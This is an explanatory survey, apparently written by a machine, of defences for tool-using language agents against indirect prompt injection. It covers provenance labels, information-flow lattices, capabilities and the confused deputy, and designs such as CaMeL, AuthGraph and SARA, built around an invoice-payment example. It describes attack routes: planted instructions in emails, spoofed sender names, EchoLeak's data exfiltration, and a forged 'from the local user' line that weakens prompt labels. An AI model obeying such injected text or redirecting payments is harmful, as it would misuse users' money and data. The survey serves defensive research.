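# Provenance labels, capabilities and attested facts in tool-using language agents

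## How an agent comes to act on a value it looked up

A language agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, look up a contact, move money or delete a file. The user rarely supplies everything those tools need. For example, a user who tells an assistant to "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email and send him a confirmation" hasn't given it the account number, the amount or Bob's email address, so the agent has to find all three while it runs. A resolved value is a concrete value that an agent obtains by looking up a name, a reference or a description.

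Other people often write the values that an agent looks up. For example, the account number on an invoice from Bob was written by Bob or by somebody posing as him. Security researchers have responded with designs that record where each value came from (its provenance), who vouches for it and what the agent may use it for. Ordinary program code checks this record before the agent sends money or a message.

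### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides tool use into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a prompt, together with a list of tools that the model may call.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name of a tool and values for its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool's code with those arguments.
4. The application sends the model a second request, which now includes the tool's output.
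5. The model returns a final answer or further tool calls, and in the second case the cycle goes round again.

The model does not execute calls itself. In step 2 it outputs a call as structured text, which the application can execute or drop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also makes this point. Any check from outside the model has to happen after the model proposes a call and before the application runs it.

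The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next and with what arguments. In most agents, a language model does this job. The simplest planner that Costa and colleagues describe appends each new message to a growing history, queries the model with the whole history and makes whatever call the model returns.

For Bob's invoice, the loop might start with the planner calling a mail tool for Bob's latest message. The application returns the message, which contains the invoice. The planner copies the account number and the amount into a proposed payment, and the application makes the payment and returns a receipt. The planner then looks up Bob's address in the contacts and proposes a message to it. After the message is sent, the model writes a short answer for the user.

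Two of those calls only fetch information. The payment and the message are consequential actions, meaning tool calls with an effect that matters outside the agent. A deletion would be another. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "retrieval" tools and "action" tools. The distinction isn't exact, since even a web search can leave a trace that outsiders see, such as in the visited site's traffic statistics.

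### Instructions and fetched text share one context

On each pass through the loop, the model receives the tool definitions, the original prompt, and all its earlier calls and their outputs. Developers write this history as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). As Costa and colleagues explain, the software then serialises the list into a single string for the model to process, so the user's request and the text of Bob's email are in the same string. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) makes the same point about a tool result that mixes a genuine bug report with planted instructions, which the model receives as one continuous string with no difference in syntax between the two.

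Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine can never interpret the field's contents as a command. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says he chose the name "prompt injection" because he saw the same mistake in language models, with trusted and untrusted text joined in one stream of tokens. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. He argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the SQL solution doesn't carry over, because a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no separate channel for commands. He concludes that prompt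 injection may never have a complete fix. The two agree on the mechanism and differ mainly on whether the name encourages false hope.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user places text in something the agent will read on the user's behalf, and the model misinterprets that text as instructions. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, lists web pages, emails, shared documents, tool outputs and plain text files as possible carriers. It also notes that an injection is not automatically a vulnerability, because developers put text into a prompt so that it will influence the output. That influence becomes a security problem only when private data leaks or the agent does something the user didn't intend.

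### Who wrote each value in the example

The request to pay Bob's invoice brings together values with quite different histories.

| Value | Location | Possible writers | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request: "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email and send him a confirmation" | The user's message in the conversation | The user | Sets the task |
| Payee and account number on the invoice | Body or attachment of an email in the user's inbox | Whoever drew up the invoice or sent the email: Bob, a business partner of his, an impostor | Argument of the payment |
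| Amount on the invoice | The same email | The same people | Argument of the payment |
| Sender's display name, "Bob" | Header of the same email | The sender, who can enter any name | Helps to pick out the email that counts as Bob's |
| Bob's address | An entry in the user's contacts | Normally the user; in some address books also software that saves or imports entries with details other people chose | Recipient of the confirmation |

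Four of the five values are in the user's own account, but that is weak evidence of who wrote them. *Agent-Sentry* classifies tools that read emails and attachments as untrusted because third parties write the contents of the user's mailbox.

If the mail tool finds "Bob's latest email" by display name, whoever controls that name can influence which invoice the agent opens, and therefore both arguments of the payment. This is easy to overlook because the display name itself never appears as an argument. Even the contacts entry, which looks like the safest of the looked-up values, is only as safe as the process for adding entries to the address book, and the planner can't identify that process from the address alone.

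### Changing the action, or only an argument

Outside content can do harm by changing which action the agent takes, or by keeping the action and changing one of its arguments. Papers usually call the first a control-flow attack and the second a data-flow attack. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that one injection can do both.

The payment half of the running example comes from *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), which uses it to separate these cases. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted content. For this task, the reference agent makes exactly one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. Suppose an invoice contains text that makes the real agent send a second payment, or delete Bob's email afterwards. No invoice could make the reference agent do either, so Dongol counts both as breaches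 of integrity.

If the planted text redirects the single payment to the attacker, Dongol's test accepts the result, because the attacker could have written his own account in the payee field, with no instruction, and the reference agent would have paid him. The test checks only whether obeying instructions gave the attacker something extra, and here it didn't, so I don't consider this a defect in the test.

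A model that resisted every planted instruction would still pay the wrong account. Girrens and Wang (2026) make the general point in *SPA* that a data-flow attack needs no malicious instruction, only an attacker's value in a place where the agent will use it.

Willison describes a similar case in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. Willison had earlier proposed keeping such text away from the planner and having a second model without tools extract what the planner needs. This protects the planner's choice of actions, but anyone who can write in the notes can still influence the address the second model returns, and therefore where the document goes. Willison credits Google DeepMind's paper on its CaMeL system with finding this flaw in his design.

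*CounterSteer* (2026) ranks the hijacking of a tool as more severe than the manipulation of a parameter, while *AttriGuard* (2026) considers data-flow attacks harder to defend against, because restricting the agent's tools achieves nothing when the attacker wants the same tool as the user. These judgements are compatible, since one is about severity and the other about difficulty of defence. An assistant that may only read mail, pay once and send one message can't make a second payment or delete anything, but it can still send the one payment to a stranger. Checking only the arguments leaves the opposite gap. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a defence called PACT that checks where security-relevant arguments came from but doesn't cover attacks in which the model picks a dangerous tool and fills it with trusted constants.

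A blanket ban on outside values would close the argument route but make the agent useless. Classical integrity requires that untrusted inputs never influence trusted outputs, and, as Dongol observes, a useful agent breaks that rule by design whenever it pays the amount on an invoice or replies to a sender. The problem is harder when the agent stores a value and uses it later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, the agent stores an invoice's details on Monday and the user asks it to pay on Tuesday. The account number then comes from the agent's own memory, although an outsider wrote it.

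### What the usual threat model trusts

A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot control. In the usual one, designers trust the user, the planner's model and the tools, but distrust the data the tools return. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages and the agent's configuration, including the model, the system messages and the tool descriptions. Their attacker can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of certain tool calls. A search of a corporate database returns trusted, confidential data, while a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data. *CounterSteer* describes the standard setting as one where the attacker controls only the content of tool results, and traces it to AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents, and LLMail-Inject, a public email-based attack challenge.

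Trusting the model means assuming that the attacker hasn't altered it. A trusted model may still follow injected instructions. *ToolFence* (2026) assumes that the attacker can't alter the model, but explicitly doesn't assume that the model can resist injections. *AGATE* (2026) adds that a model's own claim that an action is safe or approved is no reason to allow it.

Some designs trust fewer parts of the system. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats the planner and every argument it proposes as untrusted, partly because a wrong value can come from trusted material without any attack. For example, a planner could take last year's account number from one of Bob's genuine emails and use it in this year's payment. Girrens and Wang do not assume that tools are trustworthy. Their attacker may fully control a third-party tool, including the description that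 the planner reads when choosing it.

### Why designers moved the check outside the model

Early defences worked on the model or on its input. Developers trained models to prefer the user's instructions, marked outside text as data, or ran a classifier to spot injections. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but can miss some. It uses them alongside deterministic defences, which guarantee, through the design of the system, that a particular attack will fail even if the model misbehaves. Willison is harsher about probabilistic defences, and argues that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security because attackers look for the other 1%. Developers can also ask the user to approve every action, but people who see many such requests tire and click yes.

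The filters failed in a product in the case of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their organisation's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee an email that, when Copilot later retrieved it, caused internal data to leave the organisation without anyone clicking anything. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and further safeguards on Copilot's output also failed. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3. The case shows that a production system was open to this attack, but there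 was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

An outsider's text and confidential data shared one context, and nothing reliably checked whether the data was going only to people entitled to read it. The data also left through Copilot's answer, with no payment or email tool involved. By default, Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential and check policy only before tool calls, though they note that the check can cover answers too. EchoLeak is a good reason to include answers in the check wherever displaying an answer can send data out.

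David C concludes that designers should rely more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious content away from the model. The Microsoft post of 2026 divides the work accordingly, with the model choosing actions and the surrounding framework determining which are allowed. The framework applies this division with a gate, a deterministic check that runs before a tool does and compares the proposed call with a policy. For Bob's invoice, the gate has to check whether the account number came from an email and whether the policy lets an email determine who gets paid, but not whether the email is honest. The account number's origin has to come from a record outside the model's text, such as an integrity label that marks whether untrusted parties could have influenced the value.

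## What a provenance label says and who assigns it

Designs based on information-flow control reduce each value's history to two short labels, the integrity label and a confidentiality label that records who may read the value. A gate uses these labels because it can't check the whole history of an account number each time the agent tries to make a payment.

The two labels vary independently. Ana, the user who wants to pay Bob, lists her business address on her website. Anyone may read the address, but only she should be able to change it. By contrast, only a few people may read Bob's invoice, which an outsider wrote.

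### How labels combine

Both labels come from research on military computers in the 1970s. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) sorted information into security classes and defined two rules for them. The flow relation specifies, for each class, which other classes its information may move into. The class-combining operator gives the class of anything a program computes from two inputs.

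Denning argued that this operator has to return the lowest class into which both inputs may flow, known as their least upper bound or join. If a system let the sum a + b flow into a file but not a alone, a program could set b to zero and move a into the file anyway. A finite set of classes with a consistent order, a lowest class and a join for every pair is a lattice.

The smallest useful lattice has two points. Costa and colleagues write L for public and H for secret data, and T for trusted and U for untrusted data. Information may move from L to H and from T to U, but not back, so the joins are L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U. If the planner adds a trusted delivery charge to the untrusted amount on Bob's invoice, the total is untrusted. Pairing the two lattices gives four combinations, from trusted and public (T, L) at the bottom to untrusted and secret (U, H) at the top.

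Labels can also name people. Suppose Ana wants the confirmation to mention both the invoice and her remaining bank balance. Ana, Bob and her accountant Carla may read the invoice, while Ana, Carla and her business partner Dev may read the balance. A text that draws on both may go only to people who are on both lists, so the join is the intersection:

{Ana, Bob, Carla} ⊔ {Ana, Carla, Dev} = {Ana, Carla}

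Bob has dropped out, and a gate that enforces the label will refuse to send him the message. For integrity, the sets list possible writers and the join is the union. Suppose the quantity comes from an order form that Ana and Bob can edit, and the unit price from an invoice that Bob and his bookkeeper Erik can edit. The total then has three possible writers:

{Ana, Bob} ⊔ {Bob, Erik} = {Ana, Bob, Erik}

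Each extra input can only shorten a value's list of permitted readers and lengthen its list of possible writers. An untrusted value can become trusted again only through endorsement, a deliberate relabelling after a check, and never through a join.

Some labels should follow the data and others should stay fixed. Denning called these dynamic and static binding, and noted that a purely dynamic system is impractical because an unclassified user could raise his own clearance just by reading top-secret data. Similarly, if the label on Bob's mailbox changed with its contents, sending him Ana's balance would make him an authorised reader of it. The account number's label therefore has to follow the number, while the list of people who read Bob's mailbox has to stay fixed.

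A year after Denning's paper, Ken Biba of the MITRE Corporation adapted the military secrecy rules to protect data against corruption. Under his strict policy, a program may read only data at its own integrity level or above, and may write only to data at its own level or below. A planner with the authority to pay could therefore never open Bob's email. Biba also described a "low-water mark" policy, in which a program may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read. The simplest labelled planner that Costa and colleagues describe works like this, because its conversation history carries the join of the labels on all its messages. Biba disliked that a program under this policy could lose the right to do its job just by reading something and regain it only by restarting, a problem that agents share.

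Integrity doesn't exactly mirror confidentiality, though. Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture slides point out that a program must read a secret before it can leak it, but can introduce bad data without having read any. A planner that has seen only trusted text may still invent an account number, and the join will label it trusted. Trusting the planner's output therefore requires some trust in the planner itself, whatever the labels on its inputs.

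### Four claims behind the word "trusted"

On an integrity label, "trusted" means only that no untrusted party could have influenced the value. In ordinary speech the word also covers who sent the value, whether it is true, and whether the user authorised this use of it. In Ana's task, some of these claims can easily be true while others are false.

| Value | Who sent it? | Who could have influenced it? | Is it true? | Did Ana authorise this use? |
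|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number on Bob's genuine invoice | Bob | Bob and Erik | Yes | Yes, for this one payment |
| Account number on an invoice that an intruder sent from Bob's mailbox | Bob's account, but not Bob | The intruder | No | No, she asked to pay Bob |
| Bob's old address in Ana's contacts | Ana typed it herself | Ana | Not any more | Yes, for the confirmation |
| Ana's bank balance | Her bank | The bank, and anyone who pays money in | Yes | Not in a message to Bob |

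An integrity label covers only the third column. It marks Bob's genuine account number as untrusted, although paying it would be fine, and his old address as trusted, although the confirmation sent there will never reach him.

Knowing who sent a message doesn't establish that its content can be trusted. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) built an agent that operates a computer through its screen. When a user asks for an email from a named colleague, their agent has to be able to confirm the sender, but that doesn't make the body of the email trusted. In another of their test tasks, the user tells the agent to ask a named colleague for setup instructions, and the planted instruction comes from that colleague's chat account. By the same reasoning, when Ana mentions "Bob's latest email", she identifies a source but doesn't vouch for everything in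 it.

A value's provenance also doesn't establish that the value is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record what agents do, distinguishes influence on a decision from evidence for it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The intruder's account number would still be wrong even if a complete and accurate record showed how it reached the payment form.

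Authorisation differs from the other claims because it depends on the use as well as the value. Ana's request covers one payment to the account on the invoice, but not saving that account as Bob's permanent one, although the account number and its label are the same in both cases. The label alone therefore can't show whether Ana authorised a call, so the gate must also check which tool the planner has proposed and which argument the value fills.

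### How much one label covers

The coarsest choice is one label per tool, as when *Agent-Sentry* classes mail-reading tools as untrusted. The operator makes one decision per tool, but Ana's notes to herself then get the same label as a stranger's invoice. With a label per result, those two messages can get different labels. With a label per field, the folder name Ana chose can be marked trusted while the sender, subject and body of the same email stay untrusted.

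Costa and colleagues support all of these with one mechanism. Tools return structured data, which a program can treat as a tree, and any node can carry a metadata field with a label. The label applies to that node and everything below it, so a tool's developer can label the whole result once or label each field separately.

Fine labels last only as long as ordinary code moves the values around. Once the planner's model has read the email, software can't tell which words shaped which part of its output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the join of the labels on everything the model received. With their simplest planner, Ana's task goes like this:

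1. Ana's request enters the history with the label (T, L).
2. The planner calls the mail tool, which returns Bob's email with an untrusted label.
3. The history now contains the email, so its label becomes untrusted.
4. The model proposes to look up Bob in the contacts. The proposal is untrusted, because the email could have determined which name to look up.
5. The contacts tool returns Bob's address. The result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read, so the address comes back untrusted even though Ana typed it.

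Designs that hide untrusted values from the planner avoid step 3. Costa and colleagues also mention a more permissive approach that identifies which messages influenced the model's response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. They leave it out of their system for simplicity.

The label on the whole context catches influence that field labels miss. Denning gave the example of a program that sets b to zero if a is zero. If b was nonzero to begin with, anyone who later reads b learns whether a was zero, even when the program skipped the assignment. She called this an implicit flow. In Ana's case, suppose her contacts hold two genuine accounts for Bob, and a line in his email leads the planner to pick one. The chosen account number has a trusted field label because Ana entered it, but only a label on the context or on the call records that the email influenced which account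 the planner chose.

### Labels in metadata and labels in the prompt

Costa and colleagues keep labels in metadata beside the messages, where the code that runs the agent can read them. A simpler method is to write the label into the prompt, for example as a line before Bob's email saying that it comes from an untrusted sender. This method relies on the model to take the label into account.

In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) measured how often models failed to refuse a malicious request. He sent the same request to agents over a protocol that lets one agent give tasks to another, and varied the label in front of it. A weak label identified only the channel the message came through. A strong label identified the sender as a remote peer, marked the message as untrusted, and was paired with a matching declaration in the system prompt. Han counted a failure to refuse even if another safeguard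 later stopped the attack. Each figure below comes from 100 runs across five models.

| Agent software | No label | Weak label | Strong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% |

The strong label clearly helped. Han ran the unlabelled baseline on a different day from the other conditions, but the unlabelled agents again did worst in a control that mixed the conditions within one day. A 13% failure rate is still far too high for a mechanism that guards payments.

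An attacker can also imitate text in a prompt. In another test, the attacker added one line before the request, claiming that the request came directly from the local user. This weakened the strong label's effect on the odds of a breach by a factor of about 2.1, with large differences between agent programs, although the label still helped overall. The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the defence, and one that did might do better. A stored memory of an earlier success or failure at the same kind of task affected the results more than any change of label did. Han describes such labels as natural-language claims without cryptographic authentication.

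Bob cannot change a metadata label by writing something in an email, provided that the software never parses labels out of message text. However, the metadata label does not influence what the model proposes, so the planner may still propose the intruder's payment. The label only takes effect when the gate compares it with the policy. Developers can use a prompt label to make bad proposals rarer and a metadata label to determine how the gate handles those that still occur.

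Protecting a label from alteration doesn't make it correct. If the label was wrong from the start, the join passes the error on to everything that depends on the labeled value. Wang and colleagues treat how a system produces its records and how it protects them from later changes as separate attributes. They found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed, a curated collection that they don't claim is complete.

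### Who assigns the labels

Lattice rules govern how labels spread, but someone has to choose the initial labels. In the design by Costa and colleagues, labels start with the data that tools read, so whoever writes or configures the tool and its data store chooses them. The design treats user and system messages as trusted and, by default, public. "Public" is a surprising default for anything private that Ana types into her request, but the design allows other labels where they fit better.

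Other designs divide the labeling among more parties. Seip and colleagues expect the user to list trusted websites and email contacts once. Their software records which files the user created and treats downloaded ones as untrusted. An earlier method, untrusted content masking, relies on website owners to mark the parts of a page that other people can write, or has a language model identify them. None of these parties knows where all the data comes from. A website's owner knows which fields strangers can fill in but may have no reason to label them for somebody else's agent. Ana knows Bob, but she may not know which programs add entries to her address book.

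Labels also contain judgements that inspecting the data cannot settle. In their tests, Seip and colleagues let GitHub, where anyone can publish code, confirm the names of repositories. They acknowledge that outsiders could in principle manipulate the site, but some tasks would be impossible otherwise. They conclude that the right boundary between trusted and untrusted depends on the setting and the task.

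Mislabelling means giving a value a trusted label although an outsider can determine or influence its content. If the mail tool does this to the intruder's invoice, the gate approves the payment and the money is lost. The opposite mistake, such as putting an untrusted label on the contacts entry that Ana typed herself, only delays a confirmation until she steps in. Seip and colleagues therefore aim for no mislabelling and accept many mistakes of the opposite kind. That is the right priority for payments, but each unnecessary "untrusted" label can add to the approval requests that Ana learns to click through.

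### Labelling the parts of a screen

An agent that works through screenshots has no structured tool results to carry labels. Bob's text and the mail program's own buttons reach it as pixels in one image. Seip and colleagues label each region of the screen with a single test. A region is untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it shows.

In Ana's webmail, the "Reply" button and the word "From" pass this test. The sender's name, the subject, the body and the time of the message fail it. The time fails because the sender chose when to send the message. This matters because Ana asked for Bob's *latest* email, and anyone who can send as Bob can determine which one that is.

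The test does not depend on who wrote the text or whether the region could hold an instruction. Seip and colleagues found that people and models judge capacity inconsistently because it depends on details of each platform. For example, GitHub limits reactions to a fixed set of eight emojis, while GitLab accepts custom ones. People and models can answer the question about influence more consistently.

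The system starts with the page content masked and reveals only what a rule marks as trusted, so a missing rule hides useful content but doesn't expose untrusted content. The rules refer to the accessibility tree, a structured description of the elements on the screen. A language model proposes the rules once for each type of page, using a copy of the tree in which software has replaced each piece of text with its length, so text on the page can't influence the proposal. A later check reads the text, but it can only withdraw trust. The system also discards most rules that would reveal more than half of a page's elements, and it hides a trusted element if the same text appears in an untrusted one.

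To test the labels, Seip and colleagues hand-marked 20,744 elements from 160 screens covering 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications. They compared their method with untrusted content masking, which starts with everything visible and hides what a rule marks as untrusted. Masking works only on web pages, so the comparison uses the 115 web screens. Free text here means text that lacks a fixed, narrow format like that of a date.

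| Model that proposed the rules | Starting point | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Masked | 0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Visible | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Masked | 0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Visible | 36.7% | 4.7% |

The figure is also zero for the desktop applications, and it covers 6,467 untrusted free-text elements across all 160 screens. However, elements on the same page share rules, so this is much weaker evidence than 6,467 independent trials would be. Seip and colleagues also scored the earlier method against their own definition of untrusted content, which is broader than the one that method's designers used, and some of the 44.1% may come from that difference. Most of the gap probably comes from the methods' defaults, because a forgotten rule exposes text in the earlier method and hides it in the newer one.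 The newer method has a serious drawback, which is that it hid more than half of the trusted elements even when the stronger model wrote the rules.

To recover some of that loss, the system has a shortcut that reveals untrusted elements in narrow formats such as prices, dates and file sizes, because they can't express an instruction. With Qwen3.8-27B on web pages, the shortcut raised the share of such elements left visible from 7.4% to 60.1%. These values can still be wrong. If the amount on Bob's invoice appears on its own in Ana's browser, the shortcut could show it to the planner, and the system treats whatever the planner types as trusted. The amount could then reach the payment form with no mark showing that Bob, or somebody posing as him, had chosen it.

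## Capabilities attached to values and to requests

Even a correct label on Bob's account number doesn't show whether Ana has authorised the agent to pay money into that account. To check this, the gate needs a record of authority as well as origin. The classical record of authority is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names one resource and gives its holder the right to use it. A program can write to a file if it holds a capability for it, but not if it only knows the file's name.

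### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's licence covered the directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

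Hardy considers several repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Checking for the billing file's name would protect only that file, so programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until the operators added the licence. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

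Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular write. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the error as conflating the authority to act with the designation of what to act on. Anyone who could type a file name could make the compiler use its own licence to write to that file.

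A capability combines the name of a file with permission to use it. The operators give the compiler a capability for only the statistics file, and each user passes it a capability for their own output file. A user without access to the bills can't pass a capability for them, so the compiler doesn't need to check file names. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. He also warns that when systems added capabilities to older mechanisms, the combined drawbacks sometimes outweighed the benefits.

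### From the compiler to Ana's assistant

Ana's assistant has her authority over her mailbox and bank account, and it reads text from people who lack that authority. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, identified the confused deputy as the most dangerous form of prompt injection. Later papers define the term differently, and the definition affects which defence to choose.

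*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) counts a case as a confused deputy only if the agent may access a resource that its user may not. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent with administrative access for everyone's salary. The agent can avoid this by acting with the employee's permissions instead of its own. The same fix would have protected Tymshare's billing information, but it doesn't protect Ana, because she may pay anyone and so could an agent acting with her permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition that covers any case where injected content leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. A second payment triggered by text in the invoice fits this definition.

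Hardy's solution transfers only partly. The compiler's user could choose an output file and pass a capability for it, whereas Ana gives only a description, "the invoice in Bob's latest email". If her bank already had Bob as a saved payee, the assistant could receive a capability to pay only that payee, and a different account number on an invoice would have no effect. For a new payee, something first has to read the invoice and turn the description into an account. An outsider can influence that step, however strictly the system enforces the capability afterwards.

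### The dual-model pattern

Willison's 2023 proposal separates reading from acting. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes work between them. If Ana asks for a summary of her latest email, the pattern works like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a variable name.
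2. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller inserts the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary under a second variable name and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display the second variable, and Ana sees the summary.

The privileged model works only with the variable names, so a sentence in the email can't make it call another tool. Willison allowed one exception, for output the controller can check against a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". He still called the solution "pretty bad". One programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would remove the protection, and a malicious summary could still lead the user to copy out private data.

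A variable name in this pattern also doesn't show where its value came from, so the controller would put an intruder's account number straight into the payment. Google DeepMind's researchers found this flaw in the design, as mentioned earlier.

A related pattern fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, whom they name. Text in the calendar can corrupt the body of that email but can't change the recipient, because the plan already contains the address. Ana's plan can't contain Bob's account number from the start, because she doesn't know it.

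### CaMeL: a plan in code and a record on each value

CaMeL (2025), the DeepMind system, keeps the two models and adds a record to each value. According to Willison, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. It does this from the request alone, before any outside text arrives. For Ana's request, a program in the style of his example might look like this:

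```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and the amount",
                                email, format=Invoice)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
address = get_contact("Bob").email
send_email(recipient=address, body="I have paid your invoice.")
```

In CaMeL, a custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. Each value carries tags that record its sources and who may read it, and the interpreter can compare these tags with a policy before a tool runs. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because they describe a value and don't grant any rights. The policy determines whether a program that holds a tagged account number may pay into that account.

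With plausible policies, Ana's task would run as follows:

1. The policy always allows reading mail, so the first line runs. The email's tags record an outside sender.
2. The quarantined model returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format. Both inherit the email's tags. The format rules out a sentence in the account field, but not an intruder's account number.
3. Before the payment, the interpreter finds that the account number came from an email. If the policy accepts only known payees, the interpreter stops and asks Ana.
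4. The program looks up "Bob" in the contacts. The planner wrote that name before anything read the email, so the address depends only on Ana's request and her address book.
5. If the policy trusts the address book, the confirmation goes out without another question. If the message had included her bank balance, the interpreter would have stopped it, because Bob may not read the balance.

The simplest labelled planner marks the address as untrusted because it has already read Bob's email. CaMeL avoids that false alarm, and no text in the invoice can add a second payment to a program that contains only one. But the account number is still a problem. If the policy accepts any account from an email, the payment will go to the intruder. Under a stricter policy, Ana must approve each new payee, but she may approve the intruder's account because it looks like any other.

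Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI, but worried about the burden on users, who have to write and maintain policies as well as answer questions. He also noted that it improves privacy. The privileged model receives only the request, so its provider never gets Ana's mail, and a smaller model on her own computer could do the quarantined reading.

Independent tests suggest that the fixed program also prevents agents from completing many tasks. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, report that CaMeL completed 48% of the tasks in AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, against 69% for their own system, AuthGraph. CaMeL did far worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often learn the next step only while doing the task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report that it completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with two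 models and 3.75% with a third, while undefended agents completed between 63% and 75%. Both groups were testing a competitor to their own design. Still, a program written before the agent reads anything will probably do badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads.

### Authority compiled from the request

Other designs let the planner read everything but limit what its calls may do based on the user's request. In AuthGraph, an isolated model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It specifies the expected sequence of tools and, for each security-critical argument, which tools' results may supply the value. A checker then compares the agent's actions with this specification.

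In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and a compromised hotel listing supplies a flight code. The specification accepts flight codes only from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the code in those results, so it blocks the booking. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the share of successful attacks from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of the tasks.

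The AuthGraph paper groups CaMeL with systems that check the form of an argument but not its origin. This conflicts with Willison's account, in which CaMeL's interpreter does track origin. A clearer difference is that AuthGraph's agent may depart from the expected sequence of steps, for example to check a calendar, if the checker judges the extra step legitimate.

For Ana's payment, the specification would have to accept account numbers from the mail tool, because she asked the agent to look there. An intruder's invoice in Bob's mailbox would therefore satisfy the specification. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks in which the outsider controls the authoritative source.

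### Why origin does not settle authorisation

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) separates what led an agent to propose an action from what authorises it. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from search results, which are untrusted. Using the identifier fills in a detail of an action the user has already authorised. If the results also contain an instruction to send a copy to somebody else, following it would expand the authority the user gave. Both actions rely on data from the same source, so a rule based on origin would have to block both or allow both.

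The paper's system, SARA, lets outside text supply objects and facts for an existing task, but not new operations, recipients or effects. It records which actions and arguments first came from instruction-like text, and repeating them does not change that record. Suppose a note in Bob's email asks for a payment to a second account, and the agent copies that account number into a draft and later reads the draft. The number has no more authority in the draft than it had in the email. Across four test settings on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded. SARA relies partly on a model's judgements about meaning, and the paper counts it as a failure of the defence when a wrong judgement lets an attack through.

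Ana's request covers one payment to the account on the invoice, so using that account number once fills in a detail she left open without expanding her authority. An invoice that isn't really Bob's is harder to handle, because the payment still has the form Ana authorised. Whether it stays within her authority or expands it depends on who sent the email, which can't be determined from the request or the tool call.

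### What review before installation cannot justify

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far an operator can avoid run-time checks by reviewing each tool or skill before installation. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code.

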